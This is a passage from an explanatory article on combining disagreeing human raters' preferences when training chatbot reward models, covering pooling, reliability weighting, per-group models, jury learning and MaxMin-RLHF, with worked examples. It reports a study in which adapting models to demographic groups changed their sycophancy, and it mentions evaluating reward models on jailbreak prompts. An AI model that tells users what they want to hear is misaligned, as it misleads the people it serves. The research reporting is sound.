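The theorem assumes that ratings are unlimited, that every pair of responses is compared equally often, and that each response's score can vary freely. Preference datasets often have only one pair per prompt, and for a single pair the Borda count is the same as the pooled preference. A real reward model also applies what it learns from one prompt to others. The theorem is therefore more useful as a warning about what pooling can do than as a precise prediction for a particular chatbot.

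### What pairwise choices leave out

A minority may have far more at stake than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users each lose one point from seeing the information and 20% each gain ten. The average user gains 1.2 points, but a chatbot trained on users' choices would learn to leave the information out. They also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

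A better algorithm can't recover these strengths of preference from anonymous choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always find the ranking by average utility, even with unlimited comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a similar result for methods without information about the annotators, even with only two types of user and two responses. Choices between two responses don't show how many types of rater there are. Identifying hidden types requires rankings of at least three responses, according to the review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026).

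Other information can help developers estimate the average preference across a population. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) examines asking the same user for repeated comparisons, which show how consistently that user prefers one response. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses how long people take to choose, since people tend to choose faster when their preference is strong. With either approach, the developer still has to decide whether the average is the right goal.

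Siththaranjan and colleagues tested what pooling does to a real reward model using HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained reward models on this data and tested them on "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer.

| Training data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
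|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness ratings | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model kept a little over half of the harmlessness model's advantage in safety and most of the helpfulness model's advantage in accuracy. The ratings differed because of the instructions rather than who the raters were, but a reward model trained without information about either has the same problem.

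### Estimating who is reliable

Pooling gives a careless rater as much influence as a careful one. Reliability weighting tries to correct this by estimating each rater's accuracy, usually without an answer key. The classic method comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate observers' error rates in patient records when nobody knows the patient's true response. For texts that are either toxic or harmless, a common version works as follows:

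1. Take a majority vote on each text as its provisional label.
2. Compare each rater's labels with the provisional ones, and estimate how often the rater correctly labels toxic texts and harmless texts.
3. Recalculate the probability that each text is toxic, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing, then give each text its more probable label.

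The third step multiplies together how likely each rater's label would be if the text were toxic, and does the same for harmless. If $y$ is the possible true label and $\ell_i$ is the label from rater $i$, then

$$P(y \mid \ell_1, \ldots, \ell_m) \propto P(y) \prod_{i=1}^{m} P_i(\ell_i \mid y).$$

If a rater is equally accurate on both kinds of text, with accuracy $b$, their vote has a weight of $\ln\big(b/(1-b)\big)$. This is 2.2 for a rater who is right 90% of the time, 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time, and zero for one who guesses. One rater with 90% accuracy therefore slightly outweighs five with 60%.

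Estimating each rater's reliability works well when there is a right answer and some raters are bad at finding it. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators sorting products into categories, two of whom deliberately gave wrong answers most of the time. With five labels per product, majority voting recovered 87.3% of the true categories, while the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each annotator's pattern of errors, recovered 94.4%. When mediocre annotators replaced those two, Dawid–Skene's advantage fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points, and a simpler rule that weighted votes by estimated reliability did no better than majority voting.

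### When the lone dissenter is right

The weights depend on the provisional labels, which come from the majority. Suppose five people label 100 tweets for aggression. One is a Chicago resident who can read gang signs and labels every tweet correctly. In 40 of the tweets, a hand sign is the only indication of aggression, and the other four raters don't recognise it. They also mislabel a tenth of the tweets at random.

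The majority vote gets nearly all of the 40 tweets wrong. Judged against these provisional labels, the resident seems to be right about 60% of the time and the others about 90%. On a tweet with a hand sign, there are then typically four votes weighted 2.2 each against the resident's one vote weighted 0.41. The resident's share of the total weight has fallen from a fifth to about 4%. If the two labels were equally likely beforehand, the method would put the odds against the resident's label at more than 4,000 to 1. Repeating the steps doesn't help, because the wrong labels keep making the resident look unreliable. The full Dawid–Skene method, which estimates accuracy separately for each label, would estimate that the resident flags too many harmless tweets.

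The method fails here because the four raters share a blind spot, whereas it assumes that, given the true label, raters make mistakes independently of one another. Torrance (1994) found that when this assumption is false in medical testing, such methods give error rates that are too low for observers who tend to make the same mistakes and too high for independent observers in the same group. Even without a shared blind spot, unreliable colleagues can make a reliable rater look dubious. *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) gives the example of a reliable annotator who shares tasks with five others, three of them very unreliable.

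Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) tested this kind of failure in *NUTMEG* with 150 simulated annotators, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority group. Each of the 500 items received five labels, and the annotators sometimes answered at random. As the groups disagreed about more of the items, majority voting, Dawid–Skene and three related methods became steadily worse at recovering the minority's view but remained accurate about the majority's. Much of this decline was inevitable, because a method that produces one label per item must be wrong about one group whenever the two disagree.

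A widely used method called MACE estimated annotators' competence, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.58 with their true competence. The correlation was 0.81 for a method that knew each annotator's group. Treating disagreement as error therefore made it harder to find the annotators who really were careless. The correlations were similar for majority and minority annotators, but they would stay the same even if a method underrated everyone in a group by the same amount.

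### Reliability in the Bradley–Terry model

Preference data need a version of this idea for comparisons. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give each rater $s$ a reliability $\beta_s$ between −1 and 1 and multiply the score gap by it:

$$P_s(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_s (r_A - r_B)\big).$$

If A is two points better than B, a rater with a reliability of 1 chooses A 88% of the time, and one with a reliability of 0.5 chooses it 73% of the time. A rater at zero picks at random, and one at −1 chooses A only 12% of the time. An older model, Crowd-BT, assumes that each rater reports the reverse of their judgment at a fixed rate, so a careless rater makes mistakes even on obvious pairs. In the newer model, a careless rater mostly gets those pairs right.

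Fitting the model alternates between two steps, as in Dawid–Skene. The first step raises a rater's reliability if the responses they chose have higher current scores than the ones they rejected, and lowers it if they have lower scores. The second step recalculates the scores, giving more weight to more reliable raters. A rater's reliability again measures their agreement with the scores that everyone's ratings produced.

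Shejole and colleagues tested this on two collections of human comparisons that have objective answers. In one, over 4,000 people judged which of two faces was older. The plain Bradley–Terry model ordered 79.01% of pairs correctly, and the new method ordered 79.21% correctly. In the other, people judged which of two passages was harder to read, and accuracy rose from 68.04% to 69.59%. The gains were much larger when the researchers added simulated spammers to the face data, up to 44% of all workers. Reliability weighting evidently protects well against spam but adds little when most raters are already trying. The creators of the face dataset had also removed workers who failed on obvious pairs, which left less for the method to correct.

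The antidepressant example shows what can happen when raters want different things. Give all lay raters one reliability and all clinicians another, and consider only Responses A and B. Two solutions reproduce the groups' choices exactly:

| | First solution | Second solution |
|---|---|---|
| Better response | A, by 2.94 points | B, by 2.94 points |
| Clinicians' reliability | −1 | 1 |
| Lay raters' reliability | 0.14 | −0.14 |

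In the first, clinicians reliably pick the worse response, and in the second they reliably pick the better one. The ratings can't show which is right. A real dataset would also include pairs on which the groups agree, such as a helpful answer and a rude one. Those pairs would give both groups positive reliabilities, so the smaller group would probably look merely error-prone when it disagreed.

### Trusting, ignoring or reversing a rater

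Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) deal with this ambiguity in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*. Their method jointly trains a neural reward model and learns a trust value for each rater. It uses the choices of raters with positive trust, largely ignores those of raters near zero, and reverses those of raters with negative trust. To choose between the two mirror-image solutions, it starts with all reward scores at zero and every rater equally trusted. The first training step is therefore ordinary pooling, which moves the scores towards whatever the pooled ratings favour. After that, raters who agree with the scores gain trust, and those who consistently disagree lose it until it turns negative and the method reverses their choices.

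Hosseini and colleagues first tested the method on simulated raters whose true preferences they knew. They ran each mixture of raters 200 times and counted a run as a success if the learned scores pointed in the right direction.

| Simulated raters | Success starting from zero | Success starting from large random scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
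| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten raters, the method succeeded in about 99% of runs if reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones, and failed when reversed raters were the majority. It assigned trust near zero or slightly above it to raters who reversed their answers only some of the time, so it mostly ignored their answers instead of reversing them.

The researchers then used the method to train simulated robots, with one of four raters always preferring the worse behaviour. In a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, the method reached a success rate of about 85%. A method that filters out suspicious comparisons reached about half that, and ordinary pooling stayed close to zero. A robot trained directly on the true reward reached 100%. In a walking task with two reliable raters, two random and one reversed, the method also learned faster than a version of Dawid–Skene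 and finished with a higher reward, about 950 against 850.

A consistently wrong rater can thus be more useful than a random one, because the method can reverse their answers. But the simulated saboteurs had no preferences of their own; their ratings were based on the exact opposite of the true reward, which the researchers had defined in advance. If former patients consistently prefer replies that clinicians reject, the method could give the patients negative trust and train the chatbot to do the opposite of what they prefer.

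The staffing ratio would also matter more than it does with pooling. For the antidepressant pair alone, the first training step would favour A if clinicians supplied 17% of the ratings and B if they supplied 19%. Later steps could then widen that small lead to almost three points, with one group's choices reversed, whereas ordinary pooling would have left the responses nearly tied.

### Reliability that depends on the question

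A single reliability value per rater also doesn't fit someone who knows a lot about one subject and little about another. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let a rater's reliability vary with the pair being compared. They simulated four teachers with different specialities and used the teachers' choices to train agents on two control tasks. The table gives the mean reward over five runs, out of a maximum of 1,000.

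| Who compared each pair | Balancing a pole on a cart | Making a figure walk |
|---|---|---|
| A random teacher | 396 | 259 |
| The teacher most expert on that pair | 756 | 890 |

Choosing the right teacher made a large difference, although results on the pole task varied widely between runs (standard deviations above 330). The experiment shows how much a developer could gain by knowing who is expert in what, but not how to find that out. The researchers gave the algorithm each teacher's true expertise, which they acknowledge is impossible with real people.

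Some pairs mixed subjects, so they fell outside every teacher's speciality. The antidepressant responses are similar, since judging them takes knowledge of both withdrawal and numbness. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried choosing pairs whose members were more alike. This alone raised the walking score to 950 but lowered the pole score to 580, possibly because the agent learned less from such pairs. Combining similarity with a preference for pairs on which the reward model's predictions were uncertain gave scores of 939 for walking and 794 for the pole.

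All four teachers in the experiment also had the same goal and differed only in how accurately they could recognise progress towards it. A clinician and a former patient may fit this description when they judge whether withdrawal can cause irritability, but they don't when they disagree about how much comfort the user deserves.

### When pooling or weighting is right

Pooling is sound if all raters are estimating the same quantity and their errors are independent. If each rater has a 70% chance of being right about whether a drug causes withdrawal symptoms, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%, and accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. If some raters are more accurate than others, weighting them by reliability achieves the same accuracy with fewer ratings.

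Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, pooled training ranks responses by average utility if each rating reflects a response's average utility plus independent random variation with the same distribution for every response. The same-distribution assumption fails when one group loves a response and another hates it but opinions about the alternatives are mild, because ratings of that response then vary much more than ratings of the others.

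If raters estimate the same quantity but all lack the same piece of knowledge, adding more raters like them doesn't help. Reliability weighting can make matters worse by discounting the person who has the knowledge. To fix this, developers can score raters against outside evidence, such as a set of tweets whose hand signs several residents have explained, instead of against the consensus.

Estimating raters' reliability cannot settle a disagreement when the raters are answering different questions. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One annotator may care most about accuracy, another about referring the user to a doctor, and a third about reducing anxiety. Each could apply their own priority perfectly and still choose a different reply. The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari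 and colleagues seem to have disagreed partly for this reason. A developer may still pool such ratings as a compromise, but should then decide how much each group counts and defend that decision as a policy. The alternative is to train a separate model for each group.

Many datasets mix these situations. When comparing a single pair of responses, raters may agree on what counts as a correct dose, share a mistaken belief about withdrawal, and disagree about warmth. Pooling their judgments about doses would be reasonable even if pooling their overall preferences would not.

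### Testing whether ratings can be pooled

Developers can check some of this before training a model. The easiest way is to show some raters the same pair again a few weeks later. If everyone is almost indifferent and chooses A 49% of the time, raters will repeat their earlier choice only about half the time. In the antidepressant example, where the 49% results from a split between groups, they will repeat it at least 60% of the time, and more often if individual lay raters have firm views. Remembering the first answer would inflate this figure, so the repeated pair should be mixed in with many others.

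If the developer has recorded each rater's group, it can compare the groups' choices. With about 15 raters per group, it would usually detect a difference on a single pair if 60% of one group and 5% of the other preferred the same response. If the shares were 60% and 50%, it would need about 390 per group. Most datasets have too few ratings per pair for this, but the developer can combine pairs that share a feature, such as all those in which only one response takes the user's side. To estimate how large a gap would appear by chance, it can randomly reassign the group labels many times. All of a person's ratings should get the same label each time, because one person's habits could otherwise look like a group difference.

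Checking for shared errors requires some items with known answers. If two raters are each wrong on 10% of the items and their errors are independent, they should both be wrong on about 1%. If they are both wrong on 8%, they probably have the same misconception, or the same items are hard for everyone. The answers must come from outside the panel, since comparing raters with their own consensus would hide the mistakes that most of them make. Before removing or reversing ratings from the raters with the lowest estimated reliability, someone should check whether those raters come mostly from one group and read a sample of their disagreements.

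Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that can warn of hidden differences in the ratings even when there are no group labels. Their reward model estimates a range of scores for each response instead of one number, and they calculate $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the text explains. In one version of the model, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness ratings and 0.77 for the harmlessness ratings, but 0.53 for the two combined. A drop like this suggests that the combined ratings depend on something missing from the reward model's input, but it doesn't show whether the difference is in instructions, knowledge or values.

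The range of scores can also guide training. When Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked responses by the low end of the range, the best version of their model scored the harmful answer higher on only 13.4% of jailbreak prompts, down from 25.1% with ordinary pooling. It lost about two percentage points of accuracy on helpfulness. However, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that comparisons alone can't determine the size of the spread, because doubling both the average scores and their spread leaves the predicted choices unchanged. It proposes also collecting judgments of whether single responses pass two fixed thresholds of quality.

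Finally, a developer can retrain the reward model with different shares of each group, such as 10%, 20% and 30% clinicians, and list the response pairs whose order changes. Repeating each run with a new random starting point would show which changes are noise. If the antidepressant responses reliably switch order between 10% and 20% clinicians, the developer should decide which response it wants before deciding how many clinicians to hire.

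## Training on each group's ratings separately

A developer who doesn't want the number of raters in each group to decide which response scores higher can record who gave each rating and train a model to predict each group's ratings separately. The antidepressant responses then each get one score for clinicians and another for lay raters, instead of a single score near the middle. Researchers first tried this on classifiers for hate speech and toxic comments, and later on chatbots.

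### One output per annotator

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) trained a model to predict each annotator's labels separately. The data were 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled as hate speech or not, with about three labels per post. The language model BERT turned each post into a list of numbers, and 18 small output layers each predicted one annotator's label from it. The training loss for each post included only the predictions for annotators who had labelled it. The trained model could then predict how all 18 would label a new post, and a majority vote of these predictions gave the final label.

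The table compares this design with an ordinary model trained on majority labels and with 18 entirely separate models. The F1 scores are again out of 100.

| Model | F1, majority label | F1, individual labels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 57.3 | – | 20.5 minutes |
| 18 separate models | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 minutes |
| Shared model with 18 outputs | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 minutes |

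The separate models were worst at predicting the majority label, probably because each one learned only from the posts one annotator had labeled. In the shared model, every post improved the part that reads the text, even for annotators who had never seen that post. The scores for predicting individual labels are harder to interpret because the researchers didn't test the ordinary model on that task.

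The split among the 18 predictions also indicates how much the annotators would disagree about a post. It matched their actual disagreement better than the ordinary model's confidence did, so a website could use it to send the most divisive posts to a human moderator.

The design works less well when people have labelled few texts. On Reddit posts that 82 annotators had labelled for six emotions, it did worse than the ordinary model on four of the six. Some annotators had never marked a particular emotion as present, so their output layers had no positive examples to learn from. When the researchers kept only the 53 people with more than 1,000 labels each, the design did better than the ordinary model on four of the six, but results varied a lot between runs. A separate output for each of several thousand crowd workers would also take a lot of computation. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues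 suggested grouping annotators who tend to agree, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that such clusters outperform both majority labels and one model per annotator.

### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that predicts the rating a particular annotator would give a comment, based on the comment and the annotator's ID number and demographics. Gordon, Lam and colleagues used toxicity ratings collected by Kumar and colleagues, in which 17,280 people rated 107,620 comments from 0 to 4.

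The developer then fills twelve seats on an imaginary jury, for example with four Black women, four conservatives and four people over 60. The program picks random annotators who fit each description, predicts their ratings of the comment and averages them. It repeats this with 100 juries and reports the median result and how often the juries reached a different verdict. The developer can also change the seats by topic, so that more women judge comments about women.

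A model given no information about the raters predicted their ratings with an average error of 0.90 points. Adding demographics reduced the error to 0.81, and adding rater ID numbers as well reduced it to 0.61. Demographics alone accounted for less than a third of the improvement, in line with their weak effect in other studies. Among the racial groups reported, the error fell most for Black raters, from 1.12 to 0.65. But the model was trained on other ratings by the same people, so the results don't show that it could predict ratings by new people.

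Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse 16 of them. The share of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times the share in the dataset. Using the juries instead of an ordinary classifier changed 13.6% of decisions, mostly on comments that the original annotators had disagreed about. Some of these changes may have resulted from differences between the two models rather than from the choice of jurors. The researchers could have separated these effects by also running the jury model with a jury that matched the dataset.

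Changing a decision doesn't necessarily improve it. A developer can select racist jurors, and Gordon and colleagues warn that a company could use a jury to avoid blame for its own moderation policy.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies the idea to chatbots, with personalised reward models as jurors. Training a full reward model for every person would take far too much data, so the method learns a small number of shared reward functions $V_1, \ldots, V_K$ and treats each annotator $n$ as a mixture of them:

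$$r_n(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{nk} V_k(x, y), \qquad w_{nk} \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k} w_{nk} = 1.$$

Suppose one function rewards warmth, another medical caution and a third brevity. The three weights must add up to 1, so only two numbers are needed to describe a new rater, and a few dozen comparisons might be enough to estimate them. But a mixture can only represent preferences that the shared functions have learned. If none of them rewards a reply for mentioning emotional numbness, no set of weights can represent a former patient who cares mainly about that. The learned functions are also unlabeled, so someone has to work out what each one rewards.

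### Group reward models and score distributions

A group-specific reward model is simpler. The developer fits the usual Bradley–Terry model to each group's comparisons, or trains one shared model with an output for each group. Groups can be defined by recorded information, such as profession, or by clustering people who make similar choices. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out that these methods usually need stable, coherent groups. But a psychiatrist who has taken antidepressants belongs to two groups, and people's preferences can change. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) notes that many datasets also lack group labels.

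Other models need no group labels because they predict a distribution of scores for each response. The version that Siththaranjan and colleagues used to detect hidden differences predicts a mean and a spread, which can misrepresent a split among raters. If half of psychiatrists would give a response 2 out of 5 and the other half 4, a bell curve with the right mean and spread peaks at 3, a score that nobody gives. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* lists two alternatives: predicting the probability of each possible score, or using the spread among several reward models.

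*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) tested a model that can predict a distribution of ratings with several peaks, using responses that people had rated repeatedly. The model predicted more than one peak more often when the human ratings were more polarised. That would help a developer find disputed responses, but it wouldn't show who is on each side. If half of the raters consider a response unsafe, clinicians might be disagreeing with users, or each group might be evenly divided.

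### Rater groups and disagreement in chatbot training

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published comparison of these choices in chatbot training. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person read five chatbot responses to messages about gender, scoring each one for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias. In total, they gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses. Many of the responses were offensive because the researchers had chosen a chatbot without safety training.

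Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, which the paper describes as men finding the responses 18% less toxic. For emotional awareness, conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants. Members of the same group also disagreed a good deal with one another, with Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44.

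Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven language models on each group's ratings, using equal amounts of data from the two groups in each comparison. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini scored the results from 0 to 1.

| Comparison | Quality scored | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
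| Trained on women's ratings, minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Trained on liberals' ratings, minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| Trained on white raters' ratings, minus Black raters' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences are statistically significant, so the choice of raters did change the chatbots. It is less clear whether the chatbots improved, because GPT-4o-mini scored their emotional awareness. Black and white participants disagreed about which responses were emotionally aware, and GPT-4o-mini's scores may reflect the white participants' view. In a check on 50 responses, its scores agreed with two human experts' 85% of the time, but this doesn't show whether Black users would agree with them. To find out, the researchers would have to ask members of each group to rate the trained chatbots.

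Another experiment compared five ways of handling disagreement about toxicity:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping all ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, and conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging, which removes the disagreement, did nearly as well as keeping all ratings. Majority voting may have done badly because each response had only about three ratings on a five-point scale. When all the raters chose different scores, one was picked at random, so majority voting often amounted to using a single rater's score. The amount of data also differed, since raters disagreed on about 85% of responses and fully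 agreed on only about 260.

None of the five methods trained on each group's ratings separately. Even the "all ratings" chatbot learned from everyone's ratings together, so the experiment supports using more of the available ratings but doesn't show that training on each group separately works better than pooling them. The experiment also included no clinicians.

### Choosing one response

A developer with separate scores still has to decide what the chatbot will say. Suppose that one model predicts the share of clinicians who would call a response safe, and another predicts the share of users who would call it helpful. The chatbot has four possible responses to a message:

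| Response | Safety (clinicians) | Helpfulness (users) | Average | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.685 | 0.40 |
| Y | 0.60 | 0.98 | **0.790** | 0.60 |
| Z | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.725 | 0.55 |
| W | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.725 | **0.70** |

Y has the highest average. W has the best worst-case score, since neither group rates it below 0.70. A developer who requires a safety score of at least 0.85 and then picks the most helpful response that passes would choose Z. The ratings are the same in each case, so whether users get a response that 40% of clinicians consider unsafe depends only on which rule the developer uses.

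Averaging lets a gain in helpfulness make up for an equal loss of safety. The developer can change this trade-off by giving safety more weight. Y scores highest until safety makes up about 59% of the total weight, then Z does, and X does once safety makes up more than about 68%. W never scores highest, whatever the weights, because averaging doesn't reward a response for being balanced.

The worst-case rule assumes that the two scales are comparable, so that 0.70 for helpfulness is as bad as 0.70 for safety. This is a strong assumption because some clinicians are stricter than others. If the clinicians had scored every response 0.3 lower, the rule would have picked Z instead of W, even though the clinicians' order of preference would be the same. Y would still have had the highest average. The problem is worse with ordinary reward scores, which have no fixed zero point.

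With a safety floor of 0.85, a response that scores lower is rejected however helpful it is, and a response that scores higher gains no advantage from the extra safety. This suits advice about overdoses better than advice about a quarrel. The developer has to justify the number, since a floor of 0.95 would select X and a floor of 0.70 would select W. The developer also needs a plan for messages where no response meets the floor, such as writing a new one or referring the user to a person.

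Keeping the scores separate is useful even though it only postpones the choice. A pooled score of 0.79 for Y would hide the clinicians' objection. With separate scores, the developer can see the objection and look for a safer version of Y. The developer can also apply a different rule later without collecting new ratings. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods designed to respect diversity can still reduce several acceptable answers to a single target. If both groups would accept either of two replies, the developer may not need to train the chatbot to give only one.

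### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned the worst-case rule into a training method. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a chatbot trained on one pooled reward model must fall short of what a group wants, and that the minimum shortfall grows as the group becomes smaller or its preferences more distinctive. Their method first finds the groups:

1. Start with several reward models, one for each expected group.
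2. Assign each rater to the model that makes that rater's choices most probable.
3. Retrain each model on the choices of the raters assigned to it.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the assignments stop changing.

The method then trains the chatbot with reinforcement learning. At each step it calculates the average reward under each group's model and updates the chatbot to please the group with the lowest. Writing $\pi$ for the chatbot and $r_u$ for the reward model of group $u$, the goal is

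$$\max_{\pi} \min_{u} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_u(x, y)\big] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

The formula uses an expected value, so it protects each group on average without protecting every user in every conversation. A chatbot that always gives W scores 0.75 for safety and 0.70 for helpfulness, while one that gives Z 52% of the time and Y 48% of the time averages about 0.76 on both. Ignoring the penalty, the method would therefore prefer the mix of Y and Z, even though Y has a much lower safety score than W.

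In the main experiment, GPT-4 played the raters, with instructions that gave two groups different preferences. An ordinary reward model trained on ten majority raters for every minority rater predicted the majority's choices 71.6% of the time and the minority's only 42.0% of the time, worse than a coin flip. The new method sorted all the simulated raters into the right groups after four rounds. GPT-4 then judged how often each trained chatbot's answers beat those of the original model, according to each group's preferences:

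| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF, first and second group | Pooled model with equal groups, first and second group |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% |
| P2 | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% |
| P3 | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% |

MaxMin-RLHF did better in every comparison, and neither group had to lose for the other to gain. The paper also reports larger advantages over pooled models trained on unequal groups. But MaxMin-RLHF was apparently trained on equal groups, so the comparison in the table is fairer. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

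Simulated raters with fixed instructions are also much easier to sort than people. The method might group real raters by their preferences for length or formatting instead of separating clinicians from patients. *MPO* (2025) adds that training several reward models is expensive and that balancing competing goals makes training unstable.

The method also gives the most influence to whichever group currently has the lowest reward. That group could be a neglected minority, strict raters, or people who want dangerous advice, so someone still has to decide which groups deserve that influence.

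### Small groups and partial pooling

Separation leaves less data for each group, which matters most for the raters who are hardest to recruit. If a share $p$ of a group prefers a response, an estimate from $n$ randomly chosen members has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error of the share who prefer a given response is about 0.18 for five clinicians if the true share is 80%, and 0.05 for 100 lay raters who are evenly split. Five clinicians may therefore seem to disagree with the public when most clinicians would agree, or the reverse.

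This uncertainty can undermine a safety floor. Suppose that 90% of all clinicians would call Z safe and 75% would call W safe, but the developer asks only five. Four out of five is 80%, so a response passes the 85% floor only if all five call it safe. Z then fails 41% of the time, and W passes 24% of the time. With 100 clinicians, these chances fall to about 4% and 1%. A reward model can reduce the problem by learning from clinicians' ratings of similar responses, if clinicians rate those responses in the same way.

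Partial pooling is a compromise between full separation and full pooling. It moves a group's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further when the group has supplied less data:

$$\hat{p} = w \, p_{\text{group}} + (1-w) \, p_{\text{all}}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}.$$

Here $s$ is the standard error of the group's estimate, and $\tau$ is how far groups typically differ from the overall average, which the developer can estimate from many pairs of responses. Suppose half of all raters prefer Response B, 4 of the 5 clinicians do, and $\tau$ is 0.15. The weight on the clinicians' own figure is 0.41, so the estimate for clinicians is 62% instead of 80%. If 40 of 50 clinicians preferred B, the weight would be 0.88 and the estimate 76%.

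Partial pooling can weaken a correct minority view. If clinicians prefer Response B because they know about withdrawal, moving their estimate towards that of people who don't know about it makes the estimate worse. A developer can reduce this risk by pooling among similar raters, so that the estimate for a clinician with few ratings moves towards the average for clinicians rather than the public average.

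*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) takes a related approach to clinicians' judgments about mental healthcare. It adds parameters for each annotator to a Bradley–Terry model, which smooths the labels while preserving differences between the clinicians. *PEBS* (2026) applies partial pooling to reward models for chatbots. It estimates how each rater's scale differs from the shared one and moves that estimate towards a common value. This makes scores from strict and lenient raters easier to compare, but the method can't represent two raters who rank the same responses in opposite orders for good reasons.

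### Stereotypes and unequal advice

One objection is that a model of "Black users" or "people with depression" turns a varied group into a stereotype. This is a serious problem for a group-specific reward model that gives a single score, especially if a developer uses it to guess what one person wants. Gordon and colleagues modelled individual jurors for this reason, and their interface shows how each juror compares with others in the same group. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) has a language model generate several perspectives for each demographic group rather than one. These generated perspectives can also be stereotypes, and only real members of the group can show whether they are accurate.

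Pooling has the same problem, because it treats the average rater as representative of everyone. A group model is defensible when it is used to estimate something about the group, such as the share of former patients who would find a reply dismissive, and when the results include how much the members disagree. For an individual user, the chatbot should rely on what that person has said. A user's statement that a drug made them numb is far more useful than their age or race.

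A second objection is that tailoring responses to a user's group could give some people less safe advice. If young users rated withdrawal warnings as unhelpful, a chatbot trained on their ratings might stop warning young people, who would not know that older users still got the warning. Tailoring can also have less obvious side effects. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) adapted four language models to 13 groups defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. It then used messages without demographic information to measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The change in sycophancy varied by group. A chatbot adapted to one group's opinions might therefore also become more likely to agree with a user who calls their sister selfish.

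A developer can train on each group's ratings separately and still give everyone the same chatbot. The ratings can show which groups a response serves poorly, and the developer can then apply the same minimum safety standard to everyone. Users could choose shorter or warmer replies that still meet the standard. To check that this works, clinicians could rate the responses that members of different groups receive, without knowing which group each response was for. If more of one group's responses fall below the standard, the tailoring is making that group less safe.

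Advice can meet the same minimum safety standard without being identical for every user. A pregnant user may need different advice about an antidepressant, and someone who can't afford to see a prescriber needs more than a suggestion to call one. Adapting the advice to a person's circumstances in these ways makes it safer, but dropping a warning because people of the same age tend to dislike it makes it less safe.

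## Deciding which raters should judge which questions

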